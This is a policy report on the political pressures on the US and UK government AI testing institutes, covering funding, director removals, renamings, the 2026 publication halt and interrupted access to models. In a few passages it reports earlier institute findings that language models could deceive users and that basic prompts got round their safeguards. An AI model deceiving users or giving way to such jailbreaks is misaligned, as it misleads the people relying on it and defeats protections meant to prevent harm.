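# Which AI test results are most likely to bring political reprisals against government testing institutes

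## Government AI testing bodies and the powers politicians hold over them

Several governments run small public bodies that test the most capable AI models, mainly for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The best known are in the United Kingdom and the United States. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain with such a body, including France and Japan. The governments that fund this testing also want their own AI firms to grow, like to announce that their country leads the field, and increasingly use AI themselves. A test result can embarrass them in any of these areas. This report examines which results would be most likely to make a testing body lose its funding, its leaders, its freedom to publish or its independence.

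Nobody has yet documented a government punishing an AI institute for a specific published finding, so this report has to rely on indirect evidence, starting with what these institutes are and who has power over them.

### The two institutes

The US institute is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order from President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred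 term for AI. No statute sets out what the institute must do, and its existence depends on the president and the Commerce Secretary wanting to keep it.

The UK's AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister, and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website still uses that department's name, but the department seems to have become part of a larger one, since the House of Commons committee that follows the institute's work now shadows a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

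The UK institute also has closer ties to the head of government. Until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and she then became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The head of NIST has also been serving as the US institute's acting director.

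### Money and staff

The published budget figures differ because they count different things. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke dated 8 November, put the US institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put US funding at about $15 million and UK funding at almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million.

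The two accounts nearly agree about Britain and differ mostly in the American figure. The American institute's regular appropriation is $10 million. It is also receiving a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer added half of that loan, for a total of $15 million to spend this year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, and at that rate the UK budget is between £60 million and £67 million.

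The gap between UK and US funding will probably widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the UK institute without saying what period it covers. Even spread over three years, that would add £40 million (about $54 million) a year, more than five times the whole US appropriation.

Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US institute. The UK institute also has up to twice as much money per head. The US institute's strength is its people, such as its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

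### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins with a voluntary agreement between the institute and a frontier firm, a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the US these agreements are memorandums of understanding. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the Commerce Department had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. Politicians therefore already had some influence over the terms on which the institute gets access to models.

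Next the firm gives the testers access to the model, ideally some time before its public release. The testers usually connect to a copy running on the firm's own computers. Few outsiders get access this early. In a House of Lords exchange in June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the UK institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. The US agreements also cover tests after release.

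Some tests measure capabilities, meaning what a model can do for someone who uses it for a harmful task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing the code to exploit it, or talking a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. Other tests measure safeguards, which stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In these, testers try to trick the model into answering what it should refuse. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a written government answer to a question in Parliament, lists the UK institute's subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems. The UK institute built its own open-source testing software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the US.

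Testers first share their results privately with the developer, so that it can fix the problems they found before launch. The public often learns of the results only from the system card, the document a firm publishes with a new model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the US institute. The US institute may have found less, the firms may have credited it less, or its results may have gone somewhere other than a system card.

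Ministers may also hear a testing institute's warnings before the public does. On 29 November 2026, the UK institute's two directors warned the prime minister in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read passages of it to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to release the whole letter that afternoon (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

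If an institute publishes a report, it does so as the last step. The US institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, but since June 2026 it has been under instructions to stop issuing reports on the models it tests. The UK institute still publishes reports, including a broad survey called the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

By the time a finding reaches the public, the firm has seen it and ministers may have too. An institute can therefore face reprisals for an unwelcome result that is never published. Outsiders would then see the reprisal but not the result that prompted it.

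### Why neither institute can block a model

Neither institute can stop a firm from releasing a model, however alarming the test results are. British ministers have turned down suggestions to change this. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the UK institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same answer the following April and described the institute's role as building an evidence base for government decisions. But in November 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt their deployment (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *Guardrails for growth*).

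The US federal government blocked models in 2026, but the institute played a small part. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. A member of the Lords said that the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off all non-US citizens. The institute seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer reported that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the test results had little influence on it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody in the federal government or at the firms is legally required to act on the institute's findings.

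Being unable to block anything probably protects the institutes a little, because they make fewer enemies. But it also means that their influence depends on their reputation and on what they can tell people, and both are easy to take away.

### Six ways to hurt an institute

A government or firm that wants to punish an institute for a finding has roughly six ways to do it, which differ considerably in how fast they work and who has to agree. Where no recent case establishes these details, the entries below are based on the two countries' ordinary budget and appointment rules.

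| Means | US institute: who can use it | UK institute: who can use it | How fast | Must a legislature agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the budget | Congress; the administration, for money outside the appropriation | The Treasury and the parent ministry | Months, usually with the yearly budget | US: yes, for the appropriation. UK: only in a vote on the ministry's total |
| Remove the head | The White House or the Commerce Secretary | Ministers and senior officials | Days in the US, probably longer in the UK | No |
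| Control publication | The White House or the Commerce Department | Ministers | Immediately | No |
| Change the mission | The president and the Commerce Secretary | The responsible minister | One announcement | No |
| Move it to another office | The Commerce Secretary within the department; Congress beyond it | The prime minister | Days for an informal change, months for a formal one | US: normally, for a move between departments. UK: no new Act |
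| Cut off access to models | The firms; the White House, by pressing them | The firms; the White House, by pressing them | By the next model release | No |

Control over funding is the slowest of these powers, and the only one where a legislature routinely has a say. This gives the institutes only partial protection. A third of the US institute's budget this year comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the executive branch runs. Congress has not been generous, since House appropriators have set a ceiling of $20 million for the institute. In Britain, the Chancellor announced the extra £120 million a few days before his Budget, and a future Chancellor could announce a cut in the same way. MPs vote on a ministry's spending as a whole, so those who objected to a cut would have no separate vote on the institute.

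Removing a director is much easier. The US director does not need Senate confirmation, and in April 2026 the White House forced out a new director after four days. The UK institute's directors are ministry officials. Employment rules would probably slow their dismissal, but Parliament would not vote on it.

Control of publication may be the easiest power to use, because it needs only an instruction and leaves the budget and staff in place. The US halt worked this way. Britain has no comparable order, but the prime minister's letter shows that publication can depend on one politician's choice. Burnham wanted the warning public because it supported the case he was making that day, and a prime minister making a different case might have withheld it. MPs also cannot count on hearing from the institute directly. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the MPs' committee was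 then called, complained to the institute's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The delay may have been only a scheduling problem.

A change of mission is just as easy, because neither institute's mission is set in law. In Britain, Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the institute's new name and focus at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 and wrote to tell the chair of the relevant Commons committee ten days later (Kyle, 2025).

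Politicians can move an institute formally or informally, and informal moves are harder to see. In the November story that ABC News carried, two former officials said the US institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, though the institute had not formally moved. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed formally transferring it to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting growth can conflict with safety testing. Some of the institute's supporters want a transfer, so a move is not always a punishment.

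Withholding access to models is the only one of these powers that people outside an institute's own government can use, and the UK institute has lost access this way. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official explained in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the firms are American and that the US applies this policy to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, and according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the new restriction was the second time in a month that the firm had not submitted a model. The White House reversed itself in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's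 testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The official's explanation did not mention any finding by the UK institute, so the episode shows that a foreign government can interrupt an institute's access but is poor evidence of a reprisal.

The US institute is less exposed to firms refusing access, because its government can restrict their sales. OpenAI has also publicly asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. The British government doesn't have the same power over them. It could pass a law to compel access, but as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond UK jurisdiction.

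## What counts as retaliation, tested on the 2025 changes

An institute can lose money, a director or part of its mission for reasons that have nothing to do with its test results. New governments rename the offices they inherit, finance ministries cut budgets across the board, and directors find other jobs. A loss counts as retaliation only if four things are true:

1. The institute has made a finding, or someone expects it to make one.
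2. A person with power over the institute knows about the finding or has that expectation.
3. That person imposes a cost on the institute or its leaders, or persuades somebody else to impose it.
4. The finding is the reason for the cost.

Lawyers in American whistleblower cases must prove roughly the same things about an employee's disclosure. The finding does not have to be public, since firms and ministers often see results first, and it does not have to be correct. The harm to the institute can range from a smaller budget to lost access to models.

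Proving the reason is the difficult part, because officials usually act for several reasons. A finding can reasonably be treated as the reason if, without it, the harm would not have happened, or would have come much later or been much less severe. Suppose a minister has wanted to replace a director for a year, and an awkward report finally prompts her to do it. That is retaliation, because without the report the director would have kept the job for longer. It would not be retaliation if she had already signed the dismissal letter when the report reached her.

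### Other reasons an institute might suffer

Several ordinary causes can produce the same visible loss as a reprisal, though they tend to leave different traces.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would point to retaliation instead |
|---|---|---|
| Refocusing after an election | New priorities apply across AI policy, and politicians announced them before the finding | The change affects only the subject of the unwelcome finding |
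| General budget cuts | Other offices lose a similar share under the same rule | Officials spare comparable offices and single out the testers |
| Rivalry between agencies | Another agency gains the work and had wanted it earlier | Nobody takes over the work |
| Secrecy on security grounds | Officials withhold dangerous details, whichever firm they concern | Officials withhold embarrassing conclusions and release flattering ones |
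| Hostility to a person's former employer | The objections begin with the appointment | The objections begin with a test result |

These causes can also mix with retaliation. An agency that has wanted to take over the institute's work for years might use one bad result to do so. Suspicion of testers because of their past employers also predates the events of 2025. In a 2024 speech, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that AI firms place former employees in government to write the rules for their own products, which he called regulatory capture. The committee published the text as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. Someone who shares his view would object to a director from OpenAI or Anthropic whatever the tests showed.

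Timing is the easiest evidence to get when choosing between these explanations, and the easiest to read too much into. An institute that reports every month will always have published something in the month before a budget cut, so a short gap between a finding and a setback means little. Timing is more useful for ruling retaliation out. If officials proposed a change before the institute had the result, the result did not cause the proposal, though it may have sped up the change.

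The reasons officials give are weak evidence too, since hardly anyone admits to punishing a testing body. They become more useful when they are false, keep shifting, or don't explain why the change took the form it did. For an outsider, the best evidence is usually how comparable bodies were treated. If offices that have never tested an AI model suffer the same loss at the same time, the tests probably did not cause it. Internal documents could settle most cases, but they tend to come out years later, through courts or official inquiries.

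All of this evidence is meant to show what would have happened if the institute had never made the finding. A bill or speech from before the finding sometimes gives a fairly direct answer, because it shows what politicians already wanted.

### Restraint before an institute finds anything

The hardest case is pre-emptive control, in which a government restrains an institute before it has found anything, for instance by removing a subject from its mission or requiring permission to publish. There is no finding yet whose date could be compared with the date of the restraint. The evidence has to show instead that an official restrained the institute because they expected it to produce a certain kind of unwelcome result.

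Any decision about what an institute should study also limits what it can find. If every narrowing of a mission counted as retaliation, nearly all governments would be retaliating nearly all the time. But counting none would leave out the most successful suppression, because an institute that cannot study a subject never produces the result that would reveal the motive. A reasonable middle position is to count a restraint as retaliation only where some evidence shows that the official had a particular kind of unwelcome result in mind. The change is refocusing if the official merely thought the subject unimportant or better suited to another office.

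Outsiders can look at whether another office takes over the dropped subject and at how the order is worded. If the government gives the subject to another capable office, it probably still wants to know the answer. If nobody takes it over, it is more likely that the government is avoiding the answer, though it could also just be indifferent. An order to stop studying bias removes a subject, while an order to study bias only in one political direction steers the results, and it is hard to see why an official would give the second order without some idea of what the results would otherwise be.

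### The US institute, February to June 2025

The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February 2025, 16 days after President Trump took office. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she announced the move on LinkedIn and wrote that the institute's future was bright. It reported no pressure to leave and no dispute over a test. She had taken the job under President Biden, and senior officials often leave when the presidency changes hands. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. So it isn't clear that Kelly's departure was a penalty, let alone one imposed because of a finding.

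A few days later the administration left the institute's staff out of its delegation to an AI summit in Paris. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had scrapped plans for officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to attend, including the institute's representatives. Vice President JD Vance went instead, with two officials from the White House science office. The omission was still a snub, and could look deliberate because the institute had been working with similar bodies abroad. But Axios (2025) quoted Vance telling the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and a delegation from the AI Safety Institute would have been of little use to him in delivering that message, whatever the institute had found.

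The staff cuts at NIST looked much more serious at first. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire 497 people and described its AI Safety Institute as gutted. The next day, Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the cuts might prove fatal to the institute. The administration was targeting workers on probation, which usually lasts a year in US agencies. Because the institute was new, most of its staff were still on probation.

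The firings came on 3 March. Axios (2025) counted 73 probationary staff, about a seventh of the number in the earlier report. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, and none were technical staff. Axios did not say how many of the other 31, if any, worked for the institute.

A neutral rule can still be a pretext, because an official can choose it because of whom it will affect. But if someone had wanted to use the probation rule against the testers, NIST would have fired technical staff in particular. The planned cuts would also have removed more than half of the CHIPS staff, who had produced no awkward findings about AI models. The pressure came from well above NIST. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) described the plan as part of Trump's cuts to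 the whole federal government. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that the White House had ordered agency heads to submit two plans for further reductions, due by 13 March and 14 April. The second had to include procedures to hire no more than one person for every four who left.

The most suspicious change of the year affected the outside scientists who work with the institute under cooperative research agreements. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025) discusses a Wired report that NIST had told these scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". NIST had also deleted AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of them. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs, and in its 2023 call for partners NIST had asked for expertise in responsible AI.

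This instruction kept bias as a subject but changed which kind of bias mattered, so it looks like an attempt to steer results. It would also have been easy to guess what the older research would find. Smith points to well-known work showing that facial recognition performs worst for Black women. Her own team at Berkeley tested how ChatGPT responds to different varieties of English and found that its responses to varieties other than standard American and British English were 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension. She argues that calling such research ideological is itself a political stance.

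But the research she cites came from universities, not the institute. The new wording also echoes a January 2025 executive order that called for AI systems free from ideological bias, a general policy with no special connection to the institute. The instruction is therefore a fair example of pre-emptive control, though whoever wrote it was probably thinking of a whole field of research rather than anything the institute had done. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the writer wanted to prevent particular results or simply copied the president's language into a contract.

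Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This reads like an accusation against the institute, and no official came closer in 2025 to giving a punitive reason. But the institute tested models under voluntary agreements and had no power to censor or regulate anybody. Lutnick named no test, model or report, and his complaint fits the Biden administration's AI policy in general much better than it fits anything the institute had found.

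Lutnick's earlier remarks also make a grudge unlikely. Meyer recalls that Lutnick, at his confirmation hearing about four months before the announcement, praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI and said he wanted a light-touch approach built on standards. The idea of dropping "safety" from the name predates that hearing. In 2024 a House committee approved a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and Axios reported in February 2025 that he planned to reintroduce it.

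The new mission also kept the tests most likely to embarrass an American firm. The institute still had to evaluate risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and look for vulnerabilities in both US and foreign systems. But the department also asked it to search for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, with no matching task for American ones, and told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That last duty may well make the institute hesitate to publish results a foreign regulator could use.

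Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the core mission had continued under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* fell between the two, describing testing that continued but in support of a lighter regulatory approach. All three readings are compatible with refocusing.

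### The UK institute in February 2025

When Kyle renamed the UK institute on 14 February 2025, he also narrowed its work. He announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute lost some subjects, but the announcement mentioned no cut in staff or money, and it gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office.

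Kyle insisted in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, which was not accurate. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Sunak had set the institute up to examine everything from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the most extreme risks. According to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, the institute had even invited grant applications on those social harms, including the manipulation of public opinion and bias in systems used by emergency services.

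A false account of the past should raise some suspicion, but this one has an ordinary explanation. Ministers like to present a change as continuity, particularly when they want the staff to stay. On the day of the announcement, Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and got no reply before publication. Kyle did not say where the work would go until his letter of 24 February to the chair of the Commons committee, in which he named two other programmes in his department. One funds technical and social remedies for discrimination, and the other covers AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely. He also said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

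The critics were not satisfied. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told The Independent he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the remit. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics. Khlaaf (2025), of the AI Now Institute, feared instead that the government might use security as a reason to scrutinise AI systems superficially and clear them before they were ready. She wanted evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in the same press release as the change in remit.

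These criticisms are about what the institute would now miss. Meyer came closer to suggesting a motive, because he saw the change as part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump. The timing is suggestive, since Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week, and Kyle announced the new name three days after the summit ended. If ministers dropped bias because they expected findings on it to annoy Washington, that would be pre-emptive control for the benefit of a foreign government. But the timing fits equally well with a government that had come to share the American view, or that wanted to show sympathy with it without thinking about future test results.

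Meyer also thought the institute no longer appeared to focus on the danger of AI escaping human control. Kyle's letter contradicts this. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves, and wrote that the country could not afford to ignore those risks. He also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. A minister trying to avoid bad news about AI would be unlikely to do either.

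### Whether a specific finding came first

The UK institute had published unwelcome results before its renaming. A year earlier, Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute warns of LLM dangers* reported the institute's initial findings that language models could deceive users and produce biased outcomes, and that testers could get round the models' safeguards with basic prompts. In May 2024 the institute tested four more models. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reported that all four were highly vulnerable to simple tricks and that some gave harmful answers even when nobody was trying to get them.

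If a test result prompted the British change, it was most likely the one on biased outcomes, because Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit. But the evidence for that link is weak. A year passed between the result and the change, and in July 2024 an election replaced the government that had set up the institute. Kyle's party had no obvious reason to resent a result from Sunak's time in office. The institute also withheld the names of the four models it tested in May, so no single firm had much to complain about. And if ministers had wanted to stop embarrassing results, they had more reason to remove safeguards from the remit, since the weak safeguards were surely more embarrassing to the industry than the bias, but they kept safeguards in.

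American officials also had access to test results. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that in 2024 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its US counterpart. Anthropic publicised this arrangement in a blog post, which a firm would be unlikely to do if it were about to ask a minister to retaliate against the institute.

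The closest American match is NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, which covered misinformation, environmental harm and the amplification of social biases but contained no test results. In another 2024 report, MeriTalk described Cruz's objections to the guidance. He complained in the same debate that a bill would make permanent a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from big technology firms. Less than a year later, a Republican administration removed "AI fairness" from the partners' agreement. But the guidance came from NIST, the institute's parent agency, and no public evidence connects Cruz's complaint with the later instruction. His speech shows that hostility to the institute was part of a wider Republican argument about regulation well before Trump returned to office.

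### Retaliation or a change of policy

Someone who believes that the 2025 changes were retaliation can concede most of this, because they need not point to a test that caused offence. By early 2025, politicians in both countries had a good idea of what AI safety institutes tend to report, namely that models deceive people, show bias and break easily. Some of them disliked such results and called them hand-wringing or censorship. They then changed the institutes' names, took away subjects and rewrote the terms for research partners. On this view, what is called "policy" was retaliation against findings that had not arrived yet. The lack of an identified finding does not disprove this, because the changes were meant to prevent one.

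This argument has some merit, especially since an official could have been reacting to a result that never became public. The number of setbacks at the US institute also seems to suggest retaliation at first. Within about four months, it lost its director, missed the summit, faced mass firings, and got new instructions for its partners and a new name.

But these five events shared a cause, the change of president, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Most of them also affected people who had never tested a model. If the US institute had published nothing by January 2025, Trump would still have revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office. The administration would still have cut probationary staff and sent Vance to Paris with the same speech, and Lutnick would almost certainly have changed the institute's name. It is less clear what would have happened in Britain,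 because Kyle had less need to distance himself from the British institute's origins, but the wish to stay close to Washington and attract AI firms would have been just as strong.

Both sides could agree on these facts and still disagree about how specific officials' expectations must be for a change to count as retaliation. If it is enough that officials expected the institutes to say unwelcome things about AI, then the 2025 changes were retaliation, but so is almost any change a new government makes to a body whose purpose it doubts. A definition that broad is also useless for forecasting, because it can't be used to tell which findings put an institute at risk.

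If retaliation is defined more narrowly, so that officials must have had a particular kind of result in mind, nearly all the 2025 changes are refocusing or general cuts. The instruction about ideological bias is the exception, though the case for it is only plausible. Britain's exclusion of bias is a weaker candidate, because Kyle named other programmes that would take up the subject. An internal message from early 2025 in which an official named an unwelcome result and proposed the change as a response would overturn this judgement for either country, but none has become public.

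## What happened to the US and UK institutes in 2026

The US institute kept most of its tests and its freedom to publish the results after the changes of 2025. In 2026 two of its directors left and it lost most of that freedom. By the autumn, the White House was planning to take control of some of the institute's senior staff. The British government gave its own institute more money and attention in 2026.

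### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the US institute. He was out within days, and accounts disagree about whether he ever held the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The story originally said that Burns would leave the institute, but it was corrected to describe him as a candidate the department had decided against, rather than a director it had dismissed.

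Other outlets describe a dismissal. MeriTalk summarised a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites The Hill for a similar account, in which the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News also reports that the director was fired within days of being hired. These accounts are probably closer to the truth, because Burns's ties to Anthropic are a specific reason for removing him, which "a different direction" is not, and the administration was in open conflict with the company at the time.

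Four days was too short for Burns to produce a test result, so he could not have been removed for one of his own. Officials might have worried about his future results, for example that he would go easy on Anthropic's models or lend official weight to its warnings about AI. Removing him for that reason would have been pre-emptive control, but none of these accounts attributes such a worry to anyone. The objection arose when he was appointed, which suggests hostility towards his former employer.

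The Commerce Department must have known that Burns's most recent employer was Anthropic, so it is odd that the White House needed to "realise" it. Most likely, the department chose him anyway and the White House overruled it. If so, the two already disagreed about the institute in April, before most of the year's other events.

### The missing web page

In May a web page about the institute's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared. It is hard to infer much from this. Someone may have objected to the page, the announcement may have come before the White House had settled its own plans for testing, or a web team may have moved the page. A test result is one of the less likely causes, because the page was about agreements to test models, not results.

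### Executive Order 14409 and the publication halt

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), it lets AI developers voluntarily submit a new model for up to 30 days of classified government testing before releasing it more widely. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation. The order makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for setting up the tests. The Commerce Department, whose institute was already testing these models, gets only a consultative role.

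Not all of these agencies were obvious choices. The Brennan Center, a critic of the administration, points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. The National Security Agency understands hacking, but an order meant to give the work to the most experienced testers of AI models would surely have given the institute a larger role.

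Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The institute would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the paper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

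The need to keep hacking capabilities secret is a plausible reason for withholding test results. Attackers could use a public report on how well a new model finds and exploits software flaws to decide which model to try to obtain. It would also be awkward for one part of the government to publish results on models that another part was testing in secret.

But secrecy doesn't explain why the halt was so broad. Officials could have let the institute publish its reports without the dangerous details, or publish only on subjects that have little to do with hacking or weapons. The halt also had at least one exception, a report the institute published on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Officials had described the halt as a pause, but in November, five months later, ABC News reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

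Rivalry between agencies explains the breadth better. A testing office that cannot publish loses much of its standing, which helps anyone who wants to take over its work. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted with enough urgency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also reportedly been out of favour at one time, partly because he lacked a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction. With three senior officials competing over AI, the institute could have lost influence whatever its tests had shown.

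Gizmodo's summary doesn't mention a particular result that prompted the halt, but the timing makes a result for Mythos an obvious candidate. The Journal's story appeared in the same week that Anthropic released Fable, the public version of Mythos, and a few days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The administration had threatened such controls a couple of weeks earlier. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the administration made the threat after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

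However, the warning that led to the controls seems to have come from a private company, not the institute. The Brennan Center attributes the controls to another company's tip about a loophole in the models' restrictions, and Axios reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Bessent. The most consequential finding about an AI model that month therefore led the government to punish the developer but, as far as anyone knows, not the people who found the problem.

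Of all the events of 2026, the halt comes closest to pre-emptive control, because officials reportedly had certain kinds of results in mind. It was secrecy on security grounds if they feared that attackers would use the reports, but closer to a reprisal if they feared that the public would read how dangerous the models had become. Some officials may have feared both, and a newspaper story based on unnamed sources is not enough to establish how much each fear mattered.

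### Chris Fall's resignation

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had no known connection with Anthropic. He resigned on 20 July after about three months. NDTV noted that the administration had not said why.

A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. This is hard to reconcile with the department's statement in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without describing the appointment as temporary. A congressman wrote in a letter that Fall was instead ousted.

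The two accounts may be closer than they look. The same Commerce official said that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had been sworn in only on 30 June, so he must have started looking for a successor almost as soon as he arrived, while Fall was still in the job. That is equally consistent with a temporary director reaching the end of his term and with superiors deciding to replace him and allowing him to resign. But if the department had planned his departure since April, it would probably have had a successor ready by July. Instead, it said it would announce a new director within weeks. In early November the institute still had no permanent director, and Raman was doing both jobs.

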